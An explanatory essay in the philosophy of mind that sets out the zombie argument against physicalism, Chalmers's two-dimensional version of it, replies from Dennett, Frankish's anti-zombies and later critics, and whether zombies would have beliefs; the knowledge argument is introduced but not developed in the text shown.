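# Qualia, thought and the case against physicalism: whether feeling that can be separated from thinking supports the zombie and knowledge arguments

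## Feeling, thinking and the claim that everything is physical

The zombie argument and the knowledge argument are both arguments that consciousness is not physical. The zombie argument is about an imaginary creature, a zombie, that is physically identical to a conscious person but feels nothing. The knowledge argument is about Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. If either argument works, even a complete physics, with all the chemistry and neuroscience based on it, would leave something out of its description of the world.

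The zombie and knowledge arguments both rely on a familiar contrast: how an experience feels seems to be one thing, and what a mind does with it (noticing, believing, remembering, reporting) seems to be another. Few people deny this contrast. The dispute is about how fundamental it is, and much of the disagreement arises because writers use the same words in different senses.

### Qualia

Roasting coffee smells a certain way to the person who smells it, and a sharp pain in the finger feels a certain, very different way. Philosophers call these felt characters *qualia* (singular *quale*). In the broad sense, the word means only what an experience is like for the one who has it, and leaves open whether that is physical. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) uses it this way in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, although he thinks qualia are not physical. *Zombies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia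 of Philosophy, points out that physicalists can use the word this way too and add that qualia are physical.

Some philosophers have used the word "qualia" more narrowly. In 1929, C. I. Lewis used it for properties of "sense-data", inner objects that some philosophers thought we perceive instead of the outer world. The word lost its connection to that theory only later in the century, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A stronger definition has also survived, which Daniel Dennett set out in *Quining Qualia* (1988) to attack it. On this definition, qualia are properties that nobody can put into words (ineffable), that experiences have in themselves, apart from their relations to anything else (intrinsic), that no outsider can check (private), and that the person having the experience knows directly. Dennett granted that conscious experience has properties but denied that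 any of them is special in these ways.

The zombie and knowledge arguments need only the broad sense of "qualia". They are meant to prove that qualia are not physical, so a definition that already made them non-physical would assume the conclusion.

### Thought and functional role

*Thought*, or cognition, covers believing, judging, reasoning and remembering, considered apart from how any of them feels. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) roughly describes the belief that it is raining as one that rain tends to bring about, that leads to behaviour that would suit rain, and that combines with the person's other beliefs and desires. For example, someone with this belief takes an umbrella if they want to stay dry but leaves it at home if they enjoy getting wet.

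This pattern of causes and effects is the belief's *functional role*, and functionalism is the theory that a mental state's role makes it the kind of state it is. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a deliberately simple version for pain, in which pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity may play that role in human beings. If a silicon state played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too.

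Many philosophers think this kind of account is about right for belief. Pain is harder because the word refers both to a set of causes and effects and to a feeling of hurt. People seldom notice the difference, since the two nearly always occur together. Chalmers calls the first "psychological pain" and the second "phenomenal pain", and at that stage he leaves open whether they are the same thing. A functionalist about feeling holds that they are.

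### Physicalism

Physicalism, carefully stated, says that the physical facts *fix* all the facts. Its slogan, that everything is physical, sounds false if taken literally, since there seems to be no physical object that is the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. *Physicalism* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the careful version with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture printed in dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and blank spaces, so two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless they differ in at least one dot. According to physicalism, the physical facts fix the facts about courts, kangaroos, beliefs and pains in the same way that the dots fix the symmetry.

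Philosophers test this by asking about possible worlds, which are complete ways the universe might have been. If physicalism is true, any exact physical copy of our world, with nothing added, is a copy of it in every respect. The words "with nothing added" exclude worlds that match ours atom for atom but also contain angels made of ectoplasm. The possibility of such a world does not refute physicalism, because that world would still contain everything in ours. But if a physical copy of our world could lack something ours has, physicalism would be false.

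The test is better at refuting physicalism than at supporting it. If a physical copy without feelings is possible, physicalism is false. But if no such copy is possible, a dualist (someone who holds that the mental is distinct from the physical) may still say that feelings are non-physical and accompany certain physical states in every possible world. So the zombie argument could fail even if physicalism is false.

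### The epistemic gap

A perfect reasoner with a complete description of the physical world, down to the position of every particle at every moment, could work out the shapes of things, how they move and interact, and from there which of them are alive. Chalmers remarks that if the description includes a living kangaroo, nothing more has to be added to make it alive. But the reasoner doesn't seem able to work out what coffee smells like to people, even though the description covers the molecules, the receptors in the nose, the activity in the brain and the words "what a lovely smell". This apparent impossibility of working out facts about feeling from physical facts by reasoning alone is called the *epistemic gap* (*epistemic* means "to do with knowledge").

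Physicalists have two main responses to this gap. *Type-A* physicalists deny that it survives reflection. Their favourite comparison is with life. Being alive consists in doing things like growing, metabolising and reproducing, so it would be a muddle to insist that a biologist who had explained these had still not explained why an animal is alive. Type-A physicalists say the same about the smell of coffee. Once we have explained how a person detects, recognises, enjoys and describes it, they argue, nothing about the smell is left to explain.

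Chalmers replies that the comparison with vitalism fails. Vitalists, who thought living things needed a special non-physical principle, doubted that physics could explain growth and reproduction, but hardly any of them thought that something would be left to explain once it had. This removes the precedent, but it does not show that type-A physicalists are wrong about feeling, and Chalmers admits that the argument with them usually ends in a clash of intuitions.

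*Type-B* physicalists accept the gap but deny that it shows anything non-physical. They compare it to the case of water. Nobody could work out that water is H2O just by thinking about the concept of water; people had to discover that the two concepts pick out one substance. In the same way, the smell of coffee and some state of the brain might be one thing that we think of in two ways. Helen Yetter-Chappell, in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, counts most physicalists as type B but argues that they are mistaken.

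Feeling differs from water in a way that weakens the water model. The perfect reasoner, given the whole physical description, could work out that the stuff in lakes and rain is H2O, but type-B physicalists have to say that even someone who knows all of physics cannot derive the identity between a feeling and a brain state. Chalmers objects that science elsewhere accepts such underivable connections only as basic laws of nature, which connect *distinct* things. Type-B physicalists therefore need to explain why feeling should be the exception, and most of their effort has gone into looking for an explanation in the peculiar way people think about their own experiences.

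### Four senses of "separable"

To say that feeling and thinking are separable can mean at least four things.

Feeling and thinking may be separable in what can be conceived. A situation is conceivable here if reasoning alone, however good, cannot rule it out. A flying telephone is conceivable, but a male vixen is not, because a vixen is a female fox. This standard is stricter than whether someone finds the situation imaginable. For example, a child may see nothing wrong with the idea that pi is a fraction of two whole numbers, but mathematicians can prove that it is not, so the idea is not conceivable.

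Feeling and thinking may be separable *in actual brains*. The usual example is subliminal perception, in which a stimulus affects what someone does although they do not experience it. Experiments can test for such cases, which show that some processing happens without feeling. They are compatible with physicalism, because physicalists expect a brain that registers something consciously to differ physically from one that registers it unconsciously.

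They may be separable *under the laws of nature*. The pressure of an ideal gas is not separable in this sense from its temperature and volume. For a fixed quantity of gas, temperature and volume determine the pressure, so no laboratory could vary the pressure alone. Most parties to the dispute, Chalmers included, think that feeling and the brain are inseparable in this way. They agree that in our world, a working copy of a person's brain would come with the person's feelings.

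Finally, they may be separable *in some possible world*, even one with different laws. Philosophers call what is true in some possible world *metaphysically possible*. The gas's pressure now counts as separable from its temperature and volume, because in a world where the constant in the gas law had another value, the same temperature and volume would go with a different pressure. But the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that if some other clear liquid filled the lakes of another world, that world would contain no water, only something that looked like it. So there is no possible world in which water is not H2O, even though the concept of water alone does not tell us so.

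The dispute over zombies and Mary is about whether conceivability implies metaphysical possibility. Opponents of physicalism need to infer, from the claim that reasoning cannot rule out the physical facts without the feelings, that there could have been a world with those facts and no feelings. Type-B physicalists reject this inference. Type-A physicalists say the question doesn't arise, because on reflection the physical facts without the feelings are not conceivable.

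### "A product of human cognitive architecture"

People who doubt both arguments often say that feeling is a product of human cognitive architecture, the way our minds are built. This conflates three claims, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the other two.

On one reading, feeling *is* a functional process. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that many specialised, unconscious processors in the mind share information through a "global workspace", which works like a blackboard they can all read. On this reading, for example, consciously smelling coffee would be having information about the coffee on the blackboard. Chalmers objected in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* that this explains how the information becomes available for speech and action, but not why its being available should feel like anything. A type-A physicalist answers that explaining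 the availability leaves nothing more to explain. If feeling is a functional process, neither could exist without the other in any possible world, and the claim need not be restricted to humans, since a silicon mind with the same organisation would feel the same.

On another reading, only our way of thinking about feeling comes from how our minds are built. Feelings are then real and physical, and may even be states of a particular biological kind that silicon could not share. The architecture explains the gap, because people think about their experiences using *phenomenal concepts*, which pick out an experience by how it feels. These concepts work so differently from the concepts of physics that we cannot reason from one to the other. Type-B physicalists usually give this explanation. There is no agreed theory of such concepts, however. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's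 *Qualia*, says that he once offered one and later came to suspect that the whole approach was confused.

The remaining reading, known as illusionism, is that the architecture produces only the *appearance* of qualia. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares this with the case of someone who seems to move objects by willpower, where the sensible response is to ask how the trick works. Illusionism is easily confused with functionalism, the claim that feeling is a functional process, because both fit an ordinary physical world. But the functionalist thinks that there is a feeling of pain and says what it consists in, while the illusionist thinks that experiences misleadingly seem to have such feels. An explanation of why people are so sure that they have qualia would give the illusionist most of what the theory needs, but the functionalist would still have to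 explain what a pain is.

All three views conflict with the claim that feeling is a fundamental property. Physicists take mass and electric charge as given, without explaining them by something more basic, and look for the laws that govern them. Chalmers proposes to treat experience in the same way, with additional laws that link it to physical processes. Architecture still matters on this view, because the way a brain works determines which feelings occur. But it does so by a law of nature, as temperature and volume determine the pressure of a gas, and feeling does not *consist* in the workings of the brain. A perfect correlation between feeling and some feature of the brain would therefore not show which view is right, because each view would lead us to expect one, or at least a correlation between that feature and people's reports of feeling.

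The zombie argument and the knowledge argument both start from the premise that a perfect reasoner who knew all the physical truths could not derive the truths about feeling from them. Both move from this epistemic gap to a claim about the world, that the facts about feeling are something more than the physical facts. Physicalism is the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, so the conclusion of both arguments is that physicalism is false.

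## The zombie, a physical copy of a person that feels nothing

When a person drinks coffee, their zombie would respond in the same way. The same receptors on its tongue would respond, the same activity would spread through its brain, and it would say that the coffee is good, but the coffee would taste of nothing to it. Film zombies, by contrast, shuffle about with little control over what they do, and Chalmers passes on a remark by the philosopher Ned Block that they probably do taste something when they eat their victims.

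Hardly anyone believes that philosophers' zombies exist. The question is whether there could have been any if the laws of nature had been different.

In the seventeenth century, Descartes thought that the behaviour of a human body without a mind would soon show that it had none, because no mechanism could use language creatively or cope with every situation. By the nineteenth century, many scientists expected physics to explain every movement of the body, including speech. T. H. Huxley concluded that people are "conscious automata", whose feelings are by-products with no effect on what they do, a view now called epiphenomenalism. The zombie world first appeared as an objection to this view. G. F. Stout pointed out in 1931 that if Huxley was right, human bodies could have built bridges, written books, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism without anyone ever having experienced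 anything. Stout thought that common sense would find this incredible.

In the 1970s other philosophers took the same idea seriously and used it against physicalism. Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" in 1970 whose brain states match ours physically and chemically but who feels no pain and sees no colours. Robert Kirk put forward zombies in 1974 as a counterexample to physicalism in general, and Chalmers made the most systematic case in 1996. Kirk later changed sides, and in his article on zombies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he concedes that the arguments of the 1970s fell short because they relied on much the same intuitions they were supposed to support.

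### The argument in its simple form

Let P be the complete physical truth about our world, down to the properties of every particle, and let Q be some truth about feeling, such as that someone is conscious. If P is true of a world and Q is false of it, it is a zombie world. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, first sets out the argument like this:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
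2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Few people dispute the third line. Kripke explained the idea behind it by imagining that God has made all the physical things and fixed how they behave. Physicalists have to hold that this is enough for people to have feelings, because if God had to do anything more, feeling would be something more than the physical facts.

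Q can be about a single detail of experience rather than consciousness as a whole. Suppose that for one moment a patch of wallpaper at the edge of someone's view looks slightly greener to them than it does to their exact physical copy. If that is possible, the physical facts do not fix all the facts, and physicalism is false. The argument therefore does not need zombies, so objections that depend on how odd it is to have no feelings at all do not defeat it.

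Critics of the zombie argument can deny that zombies are conceivable, or accept that they are conceivable and deny that this makes them possible. The second reply is more common. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, a little over a third of respondents said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, and about one in six said that they are inconceivable. About a quarter said that zombies are metaphysically possible, and the rest gave a different answer or none. The proportions had hardly changed since the 2009 survey.

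### Why zombies seem conceivable

Chalmers compares the zombie to a mile-high unicycle. Nobody has built one, but the description seems coherent, and there is little to say in its defence except to repeat it and ask where the contradiction is. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims to see one, and that simply defining unicycles as shorter than a mile, for example, would not meet it.

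People can be wrong about what they have imagined, though. Someone might think they have imagined Fermat's last theorem being false because they have pictured leading mathematicians announcing a counterexample. Since the theorem is true, they have really pictured the mathematicians making a mistake. Perhaps people who think they are imagining a zombie are likewise imagining a conscious being and describing it wrongly.

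To answer this worry, Chalmers borrows an example from Block. Suppose the people of a large country such as China organise themselves so that each does the job of one neuron, with radio links in place of the connections between neurons. Together they control an empty robot body. In another version, tiny people move into someone's skull, disable the brain and take over its work, each using a phone to send the signals that one neuron would have sent. Both systems have the same functional organisation as a person's brain, so they behave as the person would.

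Chalmers suspects that a crowd organised like a brain would feel something. But his argument only requires that someone could deny this without contradicting themselves, even if they were wrong. If each person in the crowd were replaced by a neuron that did exactly what the person did, the result would be a physical copy of a human being. If reasoning could not get from the organisation to feeling when people did the work, it is hard to see why it should succeed when cells do it, so it is still conceivable that the copy feels nothing.

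The example persuades people who think a brain must feel only because they have never come across a working brain without a mind. It does not persuade a convinced functionalist, who thinks feeling consists in this kind of organisation and so must say that the crowd feels and that the question only seemed open. A physicalist who thinks feeling depends on biology may say that replacing the neurons with people removes the feeling. Chalmers can grant that it might, since his point is that nothing in the concept of a neuron would let anyone work this out.

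Another objection is that nobody can imagine a brain, with its billions of cells. Chalmers replies that the detail could only matter by giving the system some capacity, such as recognising things or reporting on its own states, and we can imagine a system with those capacities without picturing each cell. Daniel Stoljar raises a more serious objection. He argues that we probably don't know all the relevant physical facts, and someone who did might see at once that zombies make no sense. Chalmers answers that physics describes structure and how it changes over time, and that new discoveries are likely to describe more of the same. We could derive feeling from such facts only if the concept of feeling were a concept of structure or function.

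A lot therefore depends on whether "feeling" can be defined by function, and Chalmers thinks it can't. Defining consciousness as, say, the ability to report on one's own states makes it easy to explain, but he says one might as well define "world peace" as "a ham sandwich". He also points out that functional concepts have vague boundaries. Whether bacteria learn depends partly on how strictly we define "learn", but whether there is anything it is like to be a mouse does not seem to be up to us. A functionalist can reply that consciousness only seems to have a sharp boundary, and that this is one more intuition we should not trust.

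### Dennett's objection: consciousness is not a removable part

Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, argues that people who claim to conceive of zombies always end up imagining something less capable. His example is a paper by Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, who thought it very unlikely that zombies would develop a vocabulary for mental states. But zombies behave exactly as we do, so they would be just as likely as we were to start talking about pains and wishes. Dennett found that his students were open to the same kind of mistake. A zombie would pull its hand off a hot stove and then show every sign a person shows of dreading the next burn, though it is easy to imagine one that only pulls its hand away.

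Dennett thinks this mistake comes from treating consciousness as a "single wonderful separable thing" rather than a large collection of capacities for handling information. Pain in simple animals may involve little more than a damage sensor connected fairly directly to a movement. In humans, other plans can override the signal, and the conflict leaves memories, complaints, a wish for revenge and a resolve to be more careful. Dennett thinks the hurting is spread across effects like these. A zombie would have all of them, so on his view it would be in pain just as we are.

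Dennett compares consciousness with health. Health is the proper working of the body's parts, not an extra part, so nobody can imagine taking it away while every organ goes on working perfectly. It would therefore be a muddle to argue that health is useless because something unhealthy could in principle swim the English Channel or climb Everest. Dennett says that removing consciousness while leaving all of cognition intact is "an entirely bogus feat of imagination" of the same sort.

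The comparison holds only if feeling is related to the brain's capacities as health is related to the body's. A body with the right capacities must be healthy, because "healthy" means roughly that the body is working as it should. Dennett needs a similar account of what it is to hurt, one which implies that anything with the right alarms, memories and complaints is hurting. His essay sketches how these capacities might have evolved and claims that explaining them answers every real question about consciousness. But that claim is the one in dispute, and at this point in the essay Dennett only asks his readers to consider it.

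Whether consciousness is one thing or many also matters less than it seems, because even if it is a collection of a hundred capacities, we can still ask of each one whether using it has to feel like anything. The wallpaper example does not involve removing consciousness. Dennett would say that if two people react to the wallpaper in exactly the same way, it looks the same to both of them, but this again relies on the missing account of feeling. The essay does show that the ease of picturing zombies is poor evidence that they are coherent, since even professional philosophers picture them wrongly. This leaves Chalmers relying mainly on the argument that no functional definition of feeling works.

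Some critics suspect that zombies are conceivable only to people who already think, like Huxley, that feelings have no effects. John Perry argues that if we thought feelings had effects, we would not expect everything to go on the same without them. But many type-B physicalists believe that pain makes people wince and still find zombies conceivable. A dualist who thinks feelings act on the body can conceive of zombies too, by imagining a world in which something else fills the gaps that the missing feelings would leave. Chalmers concludes that the premise that zombies are conceivable does not depend on any view about what feelings do. It is harder to say whether a zombie's remarks about its feelings express beliefs, and whether they are mistaken.

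### What "water is H2O" shows about possibility

Most physicalists who grant that zombies are conceivable deny that this shows they are possible. They compare zombies to water that is not H2O, which is conceivable but, if Kripke is right, impossible.

Chalmers replies that we can apply a word to a possible world in two ways, and that the water example looks like a counterexample only if we confuse the two. The example is set on Twin Earth, a possible world where the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain is XYZ, a different chemical from H2O.

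One way to judge is to suppose that our own world has turned out to be like Twin Earth, so that chemists made a mistake and our lakes have always contained XYZ. We would then say that water is XYZ. A word's *primary intension* is the rule that takes us from a hypothesis like this about our own world to what the word refers to. For "water" it picks out, roughly, whatever fills the lakes and is clear and drinkable. Judged this way, "water is not H2O" is true of Twin Earth.

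The other way to judge Twin Earth is to accept that our lakes contain H2O and treat Twin Earth only as a way that things might have gone. We then say, with Kripke, that there is no water on Twin Earth, only something that looks like it. The rule we are using here is the word's *secondary intension*, which for "water" picks out H2O in every possible world. Judged this way, "water is not H2O" is not true of Twin Earth or any other world.

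So someone who conceives of water not being H2O does have a possible world in mind. They go wrong only when they describe it as a world where *water* is not H2O, in the sense fixed by what water actually is. Chalmers finds the same pattern in Kripke's other examples. If we conceive of heat not being the motion of molecules, we have in mind a possible world where something else causes the sensation of heat. He therefore proposes a principle that holds in all these cases: if ideal reasoning cannot rule out a statement, some possible world makes it true, provided that we judge the statement by its primary intension.

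If zombies are conceivable, then some possible world fits the description "P and not Q" by primary intensions. A physicalist who wants to use the water example must say that this world has been misdescribed, with respect to either feeling or physics.

By primary intensions, nothing in the zombie world feels like pain. To resist the zombie argument, the physicalist would have to say that this world contains pain all the same. A similar claim makes sense for water, because there could be H2O in a world where it was not clear, drinkable or found in lakes. But Kripke argued that something is pain if and only if it feels like pain. If so, the two intensions of "pain" always pick out the same thing, and the physicalist cannot say that the zombie world contains pain.

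Physicists identify mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration and attracting other masses. In the zombie world, some other property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do these things. The zombie world would then share the structure of our physics but not the underlying properties, so it would not be a full physical copy of our world.

| Word | Possible world | What the word refers to if our own world is like this | What it refers to in this world, given how ours actually is |
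|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | XYZ fills the lakes, and there is no H2O | XYZ | nothing |
| "mass" | schmass does what mass does here, and there is no mass | schmass | nothing |
| "pain" | creatures unlike us have a state that hurts | that state | that state |

The physicalist can now say that a full copy, with real mass in it, would have feelings. But then the structure that physics describes does not guarantee feeling by itself. Something about the nature of mass and the other basic properties, over and above what they do, has to make the difference. This is Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only structure and that the inner nature of what has the structure gives rise to feeling. Chalmers thinks that it is arguably a kind of physicalism, but one that many physicalists would not want. So his final version of the argument leaves room for it:

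1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If so, some possible world fits "P and not Q" by primary intensions.
3. If some world fits it by primary intensions, then either some world fits it by secondary intensions too, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If some world fits it by secondary intensions, physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

A physicalist might insist that pain is like water, and that hurting is only the feature by which we recognise a state whose real nature is hidden. Chalmers answers that the same argument would then apply to that feature, because we could still ask whether the physical facts guarantee that anything has it.

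### Could there be necessities that reason cannot reach?

Type-B physicalists can reject Chalmers's principle and say that no possible world fits the zombie description, whichever way we judge the fit, even though perfect reasoning would never find a contradiction in it. "If P, then Q" would then be what Chalmers calls a *strong necessity*. "Water is H2O" is not a strong necessity, because Twin Earth is possible. The physicalist therefore needs either another example or an explanation of why feeling should be the only case.

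Some theists believe that God exists in every possible world but that nobody can prove this by reasoning alone. If they are right, a world without God is conceivable but not possible. Chalmers does not accept the view and adds that it would not help the physicalist anyway. God would exist in every physical copy of our world without being physical, and the same could be true of feeling.

The laws of nature are another candidate, since a few philosophers think they hold in every possible world. But this would not help the physicalist either, because a dualist could say the same of the laws connecting brains with feelings.

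Chalmers finds mathematics harder to deal with. There may be mathematical truths that even the best possible reasoner could not establish. Their negations would be impossible even though no reasoning could rule them out. He replies that we cannot clearly imagine a situation in which such a truth is false, but he thinks we can clearly imagine a zombie. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the claim that we can positively imagine zombies, which Dennett attacked.

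Even if every proposed counterexample fails, the principle might be false, so Chalmers sketches a positive argument for it. He argues that we use the idea of possibility to make sense of what people think, what follows from what, and what would have happened if things had been different, and that possibility must therefore be tied to what reason allows. Brian Loar, a type-B physicalist, rejects this. He thinks the world settles what properties there are and our concepts don't, so the dualist has to show that two very different concepts must stand for two different properties. Neither side has an argument that the other has to accept, and the physicalist is left with a necessary connection that has no agreed precedent.

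### Anti-zombies

If whatever is conceivable is possible, physicalists should be able to use that principle too. Frankish (2007), in *The Anti-Zombie Argument*, describes an *anti-zombie*, an exact physical copy of a person that has no non-physical properties and still feels everything the person feels. This also seems conceivable. Many people find it hard to believe that a pain could be just a physical state, but few claim to have found a contradiction in the idea. By the principle, anti-zombies are possible.

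If anti-zombies are possible, physicalism is true. Their possibility means that some possible world contains our physics, all our feelings and nothing non-physical. The physical facts are enough for feeling in that world, so they are enough in every possible world with the same physical facts, including ours. The mere conceivability of physicalism would therefore prove it, just as the conceivability of zombies was supposed to refute it.

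The zombie and anti-zombie arguments cannot both be sound, because only one possible world has all our physics and nothing else, and its inhabitants either feel something or they don't. Anyone who uses the zombie argument must therefore show that anti-zombies are not conceivable, and Frankish doubts that this can be done in a useful way. It doesn't help a dualist to argue that anti-zombies must be incoherent because zombies are conceivable, since a physicalist can use the same reasoning against zombies. And if a dualist finds separate proof that no purely physical being could have feelings, that proof will refute physicalism without the zombie argument.

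Dualists may feel that anti-zombies are harder to imagine than zombies. Frankish replies that this difficulty is irrelevant. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but neither hypothesis contains a contradiction.

Chalmers replied to an earlier version of the argument, in which the physicalist conceives that the physical facts necessitate feeling. He objected that this is a thought about all possible worlds, and that it may seem conceivable only until we think about it more. Frankish's version only requires us to conceive of one world in which a pain is a physical state.

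A zombie may still be easier to conceive of clearly than an anti-zombie. If I try to picture an anti-zombie, I picture a body and its feelings, and a dualist can accept that whole picture. I can't picture the feelings being *nothing more* than the body's physical states, which is what makes it an anti-zombie. This difference helps the zombie argument only if the argument relies on what we can positively imagine. If "conceivable" just means that reasoning cannot rule something out, zombies and anti-zombies are equally conceivable until somebody finds a contradiction in one of them.

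The philosopher Richard Brown calls the same creatures *shombies*, and he has developed the argument since 2010, including in a book published in 2025. He accepts Chalmers's two-dimensional framework but uses it to argue that dualism is false. A blog post, *The Conceivability of Shombies*, points out that what seems conceivable to someone may not be conceivable to a perfect reasoner. Zombies and shombies both seem conceivable, but only one of them can be conceivable to a perfect reasoner, and we can't tell which. Another post, *The Problem of Zombie Minds*, recommends "deprioritising" such arguments, as the police may do with an offence that remains illegal. Pure reasoning could in principle settle the question, but by the time anyone knows enough to do that, science will already have answered it.

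It is not obvious what kind of discovery would do this, since dualists and physicalists expect the same correlations between feelings and brain states. Brown must be betting that a better theory of the brain would let us see *why* a certain state feels as it does.

### Cortesi's reply on behalf of the dualist

Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, argues that physicalists cannot use shombies as freely as they suppose. He starts from the premise that whatever feels like pain is pain, which also blocked the physicalist's reply in the case of feeling. He thinks this commits us to *phenomenal essentialism*, the thesis that someone who thinks of an experience by how it feels is in a position to grasp what that experience essentially is. Water is different, because a person can know how water looks and tastes without knowing what it is.

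Suppose shombies are conceivable and whatever is conceivable is possible. Zombies are then inconceivable, so a perfect reasoner could derive every feeling from the physical facts. Cortesi argues that this requires each experience to be nothing more than some arrangement of physical things. If phenomenal essentialism is true, the nature of an experience is just how it feels. Some arrangements of physical things would then have a nature that consists entirely in a feel, and anyone could discover this nature by having a headache and attending to it. David Lewis remarked that it should not be so easy to make discoveries in neurophysiology, and most physicalists would reject both conclusions.

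A physicalist might answer that neuroscience and introspection are two ways of grasping the same nature. Cortesi replies that anyone who thinks zombies are inconceivable cannot give this answer. Such a person believes that we could derive the feeling from the physics by reasoning alone, and Cortesi thinks this requires the neuroscientific and introspective descriptions to present the experience in a recognisably similar way.

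He gives two reasons for accepting phenomenal essentialism. First, if it were false, a person in agony might not really be in pain. Second, even if the way a pain appears hid its true nature, the appearance itself would still exist, and its nature must surely consist in how it appears. Otherwise the appearance would need an appearance of its own, and so on without end.

The example of agony shows only that whatever hurts is a pain, which is weaker than what Cortesi needs. A physicalist can agree and still think that hurting has a physical nature that we do not discover by attending to it. The argument about appearances is supposed to rule this out, but it assumes that an appearance has no nature beyond how it appears, which a physicalist about feeling will not accept.

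Cortesi also limits his conclusion to physicalists who think that zombies are inconceivable and that experiences are nothing over and above their physical basis. He leaves open whether type-B physicalists, who accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, can accept phenomenal essentialism. Frankish used anti-zombies mainly to show that we should stop inferring possibility from conceivability, so Cortesi's reply does not affect Frankish's main conclusion.

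### Could consciousness be physical in some beings and not in others?

In *Physicalism or Anti-Physicalism*, Baysan and Wildman try to get round the stalemate by suggesting that consciousness might be physical in some possible beings and non-physical in others. If so, the possibility of an anti-zombie does not show that all our feelings are physical, and the possibility of one person's zombie copy does not show that everyone's feelings are non-physical. A physicalist can then explain why zombies seem possible. Suppose that our feelings are physical, but that we have possible near-copies, which Baysan and Wildman call our "Bizarro twins", whose feelings are not. These twins could have zombie copies, and the physicalist can say that a dualist who claims to conceive of our zombie copies is really thinking of the twins' zombie copies.

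This explains the intuition without showing that it is wrong. If our feelings are not physical, zombie copies of us are possible, and reasoning alone does not tell us whether our feelings are physical. Baysan and Wildman also have to say that zombie copies of actual people are not even conceivable, so a physicalist who follows them still has to reject the first premise of Chalmers's argument.

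## Whether a zombie would have thoughts about its own feelings

A zombie says that it likes its coffee, but it is not clear whether it believes this, or believes anything. If it has beliefs, it presumably believes that it has feelings, and it reached that belief by the same steps as its human twin, so we have to ask how the twin knows that its own belief is true. If the zombie has no beliefs, then *separatism*, the view that feeling and thinking can each occur without the other, is false.

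### Three positions

In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies distinguishes two kinds of zombie. A *functional zombie* has no feelings, but its inner states play the same causal roles as those of a conscious, thinking creature. A *cognitive zombie* has no capacity for feeling but still thinks, in that it has beliefs and draws conclusions from them. The zombies discussed so far are functional zombies, since a physical copy of a person is also a functional copy. Whether they are also cognitive zombies depends on how the concepts of feeling and thinking are related.

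Functionalists about feeling analyse it in terms of thinking. On their view, any functional copy of a person feels, so neither kind of zombie is conceivable.

Others analyse thought in terms of feeling, and hold that nothing counts as a belief unless it is suitably connected to conscious experience. On this view, a functional zombie is conceivable, but it has no thoughts, however sensibly it talks.

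*Bifurcationism* is Smithies's name for the view that feeling and thinking have no interesting conceptual connection in either direction. On this view, we define feeling by what it is like and thinking by what it does. A functional zombie is conceivable, and it has beliefs because its states do everything that beliefs do. Smithies thinks this is perhaps the dominant view.

| Position | Are functional zombies conceivable? | Are cognitive zombies conceivable? |
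|---|---|---|
| Feeling analysed through thinking | No | No |
| Thinking analysed through feeling | Yes | No |
| Bifurcationism | Yes | Yes |

Block illustrates bifurcationism with Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Data has a silicon brain, but his everyday psychology works just as ours does. He wants things, remembers things and acts accordingly. Block says we have no idea how to settle whether Data feels anything. But he would say that Data certainly thinks, because Data's states play the right part in producing his behaviour.

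Block recommends that functionalists respond to cases like this by giving up their theory of feeling but keeping their theory of thought. He calls this the *containment response*, and acknowledges that it arguably commits them to the possibility of a being with all our thoughts and no qualia.

### Smithies's case for tying belief to feeling

Smithies asks why anyone should define belief by its effects on behaviour alone. Someone who believes that it is raining tends to take an umbrella, but they also tend to think consciously that it is raining when the subject comes up. Philosophers who hoped to keep feelings out of the theory of mind altogether had a reason to ignore these conscious thoughts. A philosopher who adopts the containment response no longer has that reason, because they have already admitted that feelings can't be defined functionally.

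Smithies therefore proposes to define beliefs by the conscious judgments they dispose a person to make. He uses *judgment* to mean a conscious episode that it feels like something to have. A belief need not feel like anything, and people keep most of their beliefs while asleep. Two people share a belief if they are disposed to make judgments that feel the same. This assumes that each thought has its own feel, which Smithies takes for granted here but many philosophers dispute.

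Smithies's definition separates belief from behaviour. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the weather but cannot move or signal. On this definition, the story is coherent and the creatures have many beliefs about the weather, whereas it would make no sense if beliefs were dispositions to behave.

Christopher Peacocke gives a harder case. An academic on a hiring committee sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, yet she votes as though they were worse. Smithies argues that her votes alone don't show what she believes. She may have inconsistent beliefs, and be ready to judge in another setting, such as the pub, that foreign degrees are inferior. If she would never judge this anywhere, she doesn't believe it, and her fault is that she fails to act on what she does believe.

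This could become a dispute about the word "belief". Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have enough of a cluster of dispositions, some to behave in certain ways and some to have conscious thoughts. A zombie would have only the behavioral ones, so there may be no fact about whether it believes anything. Chalmers suggested that we could subtract whatever is felt from belief and be left with a "pseudobelief" that explains most of what belief explains. Smithies accepts that we may need several concepts of belief, but he wants to show that only beliefs tied to consciousness could make a person's thinking reasonable or unreasonable.

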